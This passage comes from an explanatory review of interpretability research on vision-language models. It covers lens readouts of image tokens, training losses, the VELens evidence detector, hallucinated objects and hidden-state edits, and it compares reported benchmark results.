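| Correct yes/no answers, POPE | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| Correct yes/no answers, POPE, after training only on RefCOCO | 86.8% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Typical error when pointing to an object's centre | 7.07 pixels | 6.95 pixels | 6.30 pixels |

The two RefCOCOg rows are the most informative pair because they show a readout and an answer for the same kind of task. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the loss improved the readout's overlap by 11.4 points but the written boxes by only 0.5, so a much clearer readout hardly helped the model say where the object was. Qwen2.5-VL was already good at this task, which left less room for improvement. But LLaVA-1.5 got only 53.2% correct on RefCOCO after ordinary fine-tuning, and the loss raised that by just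 0.8 points.

The gain on POPE is larger, at about 100 more correct answers out of 3,000. For this test, the researchers trained the models on about 160,000 yes/no questions about COCO images. The ordinary version learned only whether each object was present, while the version with the added loss also learned its location from bounding boxes. That extra information could explain the improvement, regardless of which words the tokens decode to. To test this, a researcher could train the dog's tokens to always decode to an arbitrary word, such as "seven". If the answers improved just as much, readable words wouldn't be the reason.

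The pointing test is fairer because both versions were trained on the same RefCOCO boxes and then tested on locating objects in a different set of 1,500 images. The added loss reduced LLaVA-1.5's median error from 12.95 pixels to 9.21, a larger relative improvement than Qwen2.5-VL's. Training image tokens to encode words for their patches can therefore help with some questions about location, though it hardly improved the written boxes.

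The clearer words are unlikely to improve the model's answers directly. The loss applies to the last layer, and Esmaeilkhani and Latecki state in their supplement that the final image states take no direct part in predicting the answer. Any benefit must come from the changes training makes to the weights in earlier layers.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also tried applying the loss to other layers. On POPE, it raised accuracy to 91.4% at layers 13 to 16 and to 90.9% at the last four layers together, compared with 93.9% at the last layer alone. If the words helped because later positions used them, the loss should have worked best at the middle layers. They attribute the result to the last layer being the one most closely aligned with the unembedding matrix. That explains why the loss is easier to apply there, but it would hold even if the model didn't use the words.

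### The same idea with printed text and with a dictionary of concepts

*DV-SFT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained each labelled image token to predict the word printed in its patch. If a word covers several patches, only the last one gets the label, because the causal mask prevents the earlier ones from attending to the whole word. As in Shi's test, printed words leave little doubt about the correct label.

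The improvements over ordinary fine-tuning were small. On three benchmarks similar to the training data, Qwen3-VL-8B's average rose from 88.7% to 89.0%, and on four others from 81.7% to 81.9%. The 2-billion-parameter model gained 0.4 points on each set. The largest gain, about one point, came on the four less similar benchmarks when the researchers connected a vision encoder to a text-only model and trained it from scratch. Direct labels may help most when a model is first learning to use images, but here too the labels gave the model information that the ordinary version didn't have.

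Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, made image tokens easier to interpret without labelling any patches. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each often corresponding to a recognisable concept. Kravets and colleagues took autoencoders that others had trained on a language model's text and added a loss to the training of a LLaVA-style adapter, equal to the squared difference between an image token's hidden state and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The adapter can keep this loss low only by producing image tokens that the text dictionary can describe.

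The dictionary's strongest concepts then matched something in the image more than three times as often. The effect on benchmark scores was mixed. With Llama 3.1 8B as the backbone, scores improved on most benchmarks for all three vision encoders tested. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, they generally fell slightly, and with Gemma-2-9B the result depended on the encoder. So although the image tokens became much easier to interpret on average, clearer readouts don't reliably lead to better answers.

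Their comparison of encoders suggests that a readout might also point to the wrong patch because the encoder misplaced the information before the language backbone processed it. For each object concept, they checked whether the image token that activated it most strongly lay inside the object's bounding box. With Gemma-2-2B, it did so 93% of the time for the encoder DINOv2 but only 20% for CLIP. CLIP did better with the larger Gemma model, though still much worse than DINOv2. The measure is strict because it considers only the strongest token for each concept, so one stray background token can cause a failure even if most of the tokens on a cat also activate "cat".

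Kravets and colleagues then edited chosen image tokens by subtracting the direction for one concept or adding the direction for another. They report improvements of 35% in removing objects and 47% in replacing them, compared with the best methods that edit only the vision encoder's representations. This is good evidence that their model uses these directions in image tokens. But they had trained the adapter to fit the text dictionary, so the same edits might work less well in an ordinary LLaVA model.

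### Refining image tokens for rare objects

The largest improvements in answers come from a method that changes image tokens at the start of the backbone. Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* to help models recognise objects that are rare in their training data. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 mistakes a bollard for a traffic light.

They first learned one vector for each object class from cropped photographs and from synonyms and descriptions that a language model had written. A small attention module then lets each image token read from these class vectors and adds the result to the token:

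refined token = original token + what it reads from the class vectors.

Hu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained this module to produce correct answers while keeping the refined tokens close to the originals. The method also compares the image with the class vectors and adds the three best matches to the prompt as hints.

They tested it on CODA-LM, a dataset of questions about unusual driving scenes. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 46.5 on its own, 55.8 with the hints, 70.2 with the refined tokens and 72.8 with both. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 67.9 to 75.4 with both.

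These gains show that changing image tokens before other positions attend to them can greatly improve answers, but clearer object identity may not be the reason. The module was also trained on 10,727 questions and answers from the same dataset, so it could have learned what kind of answer the judge rewards. The improvement wasn't specific to rare objects. LLaVA's score rose by 29 points for barriers, one of the less common categories, but by 30 for traffic cones and 24 for vehicles, which are more common.

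On a second dataset of satellite images, the refined tokens and hints raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 20.9 to 33.2. Ordinary fine-tuning helped about as much, raising it to 34.7. With only 190 test questions, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues' main evidence about the readout is a single example where the refined tokens on a bus decode to "bus" more clearly and with higher probability. LLaVA can usually name a common object like a bus anyway. A better test would measure match rates for rare objects, such as bollards and barriers, then check whether the answers improved most on the images where the readouts improved most.

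## When the right word is readable but the answer is wrong

Suppose a picture shows a red traffic light and a model answers that the light is green. Either its image tokens never represented the red, or they did and the model failed to use it. Veikherman and colleagues call the first case a *visual-representation failure* and the second a *visual-utilization failure*. The wrong answer looks the same either way, but fixing the first requires a better vision encoder, while fixing the second requires a language backbone that uses its image tokens better.

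In October 2026, researchers used the logit lens to estimate how many wrong answers occur even though the right word is readable in the image tokens, and concluded that most do. If so, that would help explain why training image tokens to decode more clearly often did little to improve a model's answers, since the information was usually there already.

### A score that compares a word with its rivals

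Their method, VELens (short for Visual Evidence Lens), applies the logit lens to every image token inside the object's bounding box, in every layer. For a question about a yellow car, it finds the best rank among the forms of "yellow" and counts how many entries for other colours rank below it:

score = rival entries ranked below the target's best form / all rival entries.

Here is one token with three colours and two forms of each:

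| Colour | Rank of lower-case form | Rank of capitalised form |
|---|---|---|
| yellow | 50 | 400 |
| red | 900 | 2,000 |
| blue | 40 | 3,000 |

The best rank for "yellow" is 50. Three of the four rival entries rank below that, so the score is 0.75. Averaging the scores of all the tokens in the box gives one number per layer, or 32 for LLaVA-1.6-7B. A simple classifier, logistic regression, learns a weight for each layer and returns the probability that the car is yellow. Veikherman and colleagues trained it on colours that annotators had marked as present on or absent from an object.

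A similar score tests whether the tokens in the box represent the object itself. It ranks "car" against every other entry in the vocabulary, so a rank of 50 out of 32,000 gives a score of about 0.998. The object classifier learns to distinguish scores inside the box from those outside it. An answer counts as having readable evidence only if it passes both tests.

The researchers used 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, which show more than 17 objects on average. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of one object at a time. Each question listed the possible answers (11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes). The image came before the question, so the causal mask kept these options from influencing the readouts.

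### How well the score detects evidence

The table shows ROC-AUC on held-out examples, with LLaVA's figure before Qwen's.

| Method | Colour | Material | Shape | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank score | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.81 |
| Highest probability in any layer | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Classifier trained on whole hidden states | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.86 | – |
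| Attention from the question's words | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.96 |

For attributes, the rank score does at least as well as every alternative, including classifiers that use the whole hidden state. For objects, it does much better than the highest probability, but attention does better still. The attention score, in the last row, measures how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the box, and on LLaVA it separates the object from its surroundings almost perfectly. The best combined detector reaches 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen. It uses ranks for the attribute and attention for the object, so only the attribute half reads words from image tokens.

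The detector can still make mistakes with an AUC of 0.97, because it has to answer yes or no. In a preliminary test on LLaVA, decisions based on the rank score were correct for 89% of colours, 91% of materials and 81% of shapes. They may be less accurate on the questions the model gets wrong, where the right colour is often hard to tell from another.

### The estimate and its lower bound

LLaVA answered 39.2% of the questions wrongly. The detector found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, and the pattern held across colour, material and shape.

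Since the detector can be wrong in both directions, Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds. They added noise to each object's box, strong enough to weaken the evidence but not to hide the answer from a person, and ran the detector again. The lower bound is

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − (share missed in the original images / share missed after adding noise).

Suppose LLaVA made 1,000 errors and the detector found no evidence in 156 of them. The published bound implies that the detector found no evidence in about 69% of the same errors after the noise. Assume that it would also find no evidence in at least 69% of the errors that truly lack it. If more than 225 errors lacked evidence, the detector would have found none in more than 156, so at least 775 errors had evidence. This is the paper's lower bound of 77.5% for LLaVA. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

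The bound therefore depends on whether noisy images are a good substitute for images without evidence. Veikherman and colleagues argue that they are a conservative substitute, because some evidence survives the noise, so the detector should find the right answer even less often when there is no evidence. However, the detector was trained on clean photographs, and noise may affect it in ways that a missing colour would not. It might also find "red" on a fire engine whose colour the encoder failed to capture, because the backbone associates fire engines with red. If the detector failed to find the right answer in only half of the errors that truly lack evidence, LLaVA's lower bound would fall to 69%. If it failed in only 30% of them, the bound would be 48%.

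The detector responds sensibly to changes in the picture. As the researchers raised the noise to 90%, the share of LLaVA's original errors with detectable evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%, while the overall error rate rose to 74.7%. (They don't explain why this test starts at 86.5% rather than 84.4%.) Blurring everything except the object raised detection only to 88.8%. The upper bound relies on the blurring test, and because the rise was so small, the bound excludes very little.

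### What a probe can read and what the model can use

The detector is a trained probe, so it may find information in a form that the model can't use. No attention head computes the rank of "yellow" or combines scores from 32 layers. But the probe has only one input per layer, so it has little capacity to learn the task by itself. A version trained on some colours also worked on a colour left out of its training, and worked better than the alternatives. The information must therefore be in the image tokens in a fairly regular form, even if later positions never retrieve it.

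A more serious problem is that the right word can score well without ranking first. In the example above, "yellow" scores 0.75 although "blue" ranks higher. If the model then answers "blue", it may have used its evidence faithfully, and the evidence was ambiguous. Veikherman and colleagues could check this by also running the detector on each wrong answer, but they don't report doing so. If the evidence for "blue" were equally strong, we would learn little from the error about how the model uses what it encodes.

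The researchers also give the probe the object's box, whereas the model has to find the object in a crowded scene. A model that reports the colour of a neighbouring object has failed to use the right tokens, so it is reasonable to count this as a utilization failure. But the probe's success doesn't show that the model had everything it needed, because the model also has to work out which tokens belong to the car. The attention results suggest that LLaVA usually identifies them, since the word "car" in the question attends strongly to the right place.

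Some answers may be scored as wrong only because of how the labels were merged. The researchers reduced 61 colour labels to 11, 50 material labels to 15 and 20 shape labels to 5, following suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Beige became white, off-white became grey, and octagonal became triangular. If an annotator called a sofa beige and LLaVA answers "brown", the answer is scored as wrong because the label is now white. The sofa's tokens might well rank "white" above most other colours, and the case would then count as unused evidence.

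The questions are also simple, and a single token is often enough to show a colour or a material. Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that relations, counting and whole scenes would need a more elaborate probe. Finding a cat and a dog separately, for example, doesn't establish that the cat is on the left. Their two categories also don't cover every possible cause of error for questions that require outside knowledge, such as which company makes a car.

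### Evidence may become readable too late

Veikherman and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each layer. Evidence generally strengthened towards the upper layers, but at different depths for different models and attributes. In Qwen, evidence for materials was already strong in the early layers, while evidence for colours and objects rose sharply near the final layer. In LLaVA, evidence for objects grew more gradually.

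The sharp rise in Qwen's late layers makes it harder to call a readable colour "unused", because later positions have few layers left in which to attend to image tokens. A colour that the lens can decode only in those layers may have been available earlier in another form, or it may have formed too late to affect the answer. The main detector combines all the layers, so it can't distinguish these cases. An estimate from only the first half of the layers would better indicate what the model could have used.

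Questions about facts provide some evidence that timing matters. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2025 studies, by Ido Cohen and colleagues and by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, on questions such as "Where is this actor from?" Models often do worse on these than on the same questions with the actor's name filled in. Both groups concluded that the model recognises the person too late in its layers to look up the fact.

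### Raising attention to the object

If LLaVA or Qwen already encodes the right answer, making it attend more to the object should correct some errors. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by adding 2 to the attention scores between every word of the question and the object's tokens, in every layer and head. This multiplies the object's weight by e², or about 7.4, before softmax rescales the weights to add up to one. An object that had received 5% of a word's attention would now receive about 28%.

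The change corrected 25.2% of the errors with readable evidence and 12% of the other errors. In a separate check, it made 4.7% of previously correct answers wrong. Its strength was chosen to keep this figure below 5%.

The difference between 25.2% and 12% supports their account, since the detector identified errors that extra attention was more likely to fix. A simpler possible explanation is that errors with readable evidence involve larger and clearer objects, which could be easier to correct by almost any means. Matching the two groups by object size or raising attention to another part of the picture would help rule this out. About three quarters of the errors with readable evidence remained after the extra attention, so weak attention to the object can't be their only cause.

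### Blue bananas

Errors can also occur when the picture conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. A model that answers "yellow" may have failed to encode the blue, or it may have encoded the blue but still answered from prior knowledge.

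For each object, they ran the model on the altered picture and on a normal one, and measured the distance between the two runs' hidden states. If the model had missed the blue when it wrongly answered "yellow", the states should be closer together than when it correctly answered "blue". In most models the distance was about the same for right and wrong answers. Across the seven smaller models, it predicted whether an answer would be right barely better than chance (AUC 0.53).

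The smaller LLaVA-1.5 is the exception. Its average distance was 32.0 for the 460 pictures where it followed the image and 26.8 for the 33 where it didn't, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Weaker encoding may therefore explain some of its errors. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the difference was reversed. Distance is also a crude measure because it includes every effect of the altered pixels, not just the colour.

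Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the pictured colour's lead over the usual one in the model's final scores did predict success, with a correlation of 0.85 across the same seven models. But they counted a model as successful when the pictured colour had the higher final score, so the two measures are nearly the same, and the correlation can't explain why the model chose one colour over the other.

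In a more informative experiment, they copied hidden states from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, copying only the states at image positions changed 77 of 100 answers from the pictured colour to the usual colour, while copying only those at text positions changed 1 answer. This confirms that the colour in the answer came from the image tokens. It doesn't show what caused the failures, because the change was towards the usual colour. Pushing the hidden states in the opposite direction improved accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points in the three models they tried.

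### Objects that aren't there

Several groups detect false objects, which a model mentions but which aren't in the picture, by checking whether a matching word is missing from what the lens decodes at the image tokens. *VisER* (2026) describes a method that looks up the probability of each mentioned object's name at those tokens. *Same Attention, Different Truths* describes a similar check on the regions that the object's name attends to. Real and false objects received equally strong attention in the mid-to-late layers, so attention alone can't distinguish them, but the words that the lens decodes in those regions tend to fit only the real objects.

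The image tokens can also be wrong. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a photograph of a skateboarder with no bench in it. A trained probe gave "bench" a high probability at some of LLaVA's image tokens, and LLaVA then mentioned a bench. This is a single example, and the error may come from the probe rather than the image tokens, but it shows that an answer can be wrong even when it matches the readout.

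### The Jacobian lens and the absent lamp

A small experiment from July 2026 shows an extreme gap between readout and answer. It used the *Jacobian lens*, which the AI company Anthropic introduced that month for text models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens treats an intermediate state as if it were already a final one. The Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to it. The formula in *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, is

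readout = softmax(W · Norm(J · h)),

where J is a matrix for the layer in question. It records how much a small change in each number of the state h changes each number of the final state, at the same position and later ones, averaged over many prompts.

In the earlier toy model, the logit lens decoded the early state (0, 5, 0) as "the". Suppose that raising the second number by one at that layer raises the first and second numbers of the final state by one each, on average. Then J · h is (5, 5, 0). After normalisation, "dog" scores 3.7 and "the" scores 1.2, so the Jacobian lens returns "dog".

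A writer on an online forum tried this lens on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 39 images from 13 categories. When asked whether an absent object, such as a lamp, was in the picture, the model answered yes all 39 times. It also answered yes all 39 times when the object was present, so its answers gave no information about whether the object was there.

The image tokens did distinguish the two cases. The table shows the median rank of the object's name among the 32,000 vocabulary entries.

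| Object | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 | About 11 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent and not named | 430 | 3,142 |

The ordinary logit lens separates present from absent objects at least as clearly as the new method does, so the finding doesn't depend on that method. The second and third rows probably differ because the question came before the image, so the image tokens could attend to the word "lamp".

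The writer then changed the question to a choice, such as "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?" The model named the right object 38 times out of 39, and 37 times when the options were swapped. This is stronger evidence than a readout because the model itself had to use the information. But the choice is easier in one respect, because a model that names the most obvious thing in the picture will get it right without checking for a lamp.

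Vo and colleagues build a similar comparison into a larger test. When a model gets a factual question about a picture wrong, they check whether it recognises the person or thing shown by asking about the right name and three wrong ones. If it does, they repeat the original question with the name included. If the model now answers correctly, they label it as having the fact but being unable to recall it from the picture alone. They caution that these labels describe the model's behaviour under their tests and don't prove what caused the error.

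### Always answering yes is not a fixed habit

The 39 false yeses can't be typical of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on 9,000 POPE questions, half of them about absent objects. The model wrongly answered yes to only 5.7% of those, but it failed to confirm 23% of the objects that were present, so false noes made up about four fifths of its errors.

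On POPE, the model would have been more accurate if it had answered yes more often. When Bendre and colleagues added the same small constant to the "Yes" score on every question, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.9%. The constant carries no information about any image, so the extra correct answers must have come from evidence that was already reflected in the model's scores but fell just short of the threshold for a yes.

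Schaumlöffel and colleagues found a much higher rate than POPE's for digitally erased objects, perhaps because erasing an object leaves a scene where that object belongs. The forum experiment differs in its wording, its choice of pictures and its unusual order of question and image, any of which could matter. Repeating it with the image first would show how much the order contributes.

### Swapping one object for another

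The same writer also edited the model's hidden states by exchanging their components along two directions, such as those for "dog" and "cat", whereas ProjectAway removes an object's direction from the image tokens. If a state has a "dog" component of 3 and a "cat" component of 0.5, an exact exchange makes them 0.5 and 3. An exact exchange left the model's answer undecided between the two animals. At about 1.25 to 1.5 times that strength, the answer switched to the cat.

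After one edit, the model described a Dalmatian on a grassy field as a cat with black and white spots on grass. The edit changed the animal but not its markings, so the model must represent the two at least partly separately. In a picture of a dog next to a cup, swapping the dog didn't affect the cup. But replacing "car" with "plane" also added a sky to the description, and the car remained.

Swapping two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The result is preliminary because it comes from a forum post about a few images, and the writer used AI assistance for the code and results. The edit covered both the prompt words and the image tokens, so it doesn't show that editing the image tokens alone would be enough.
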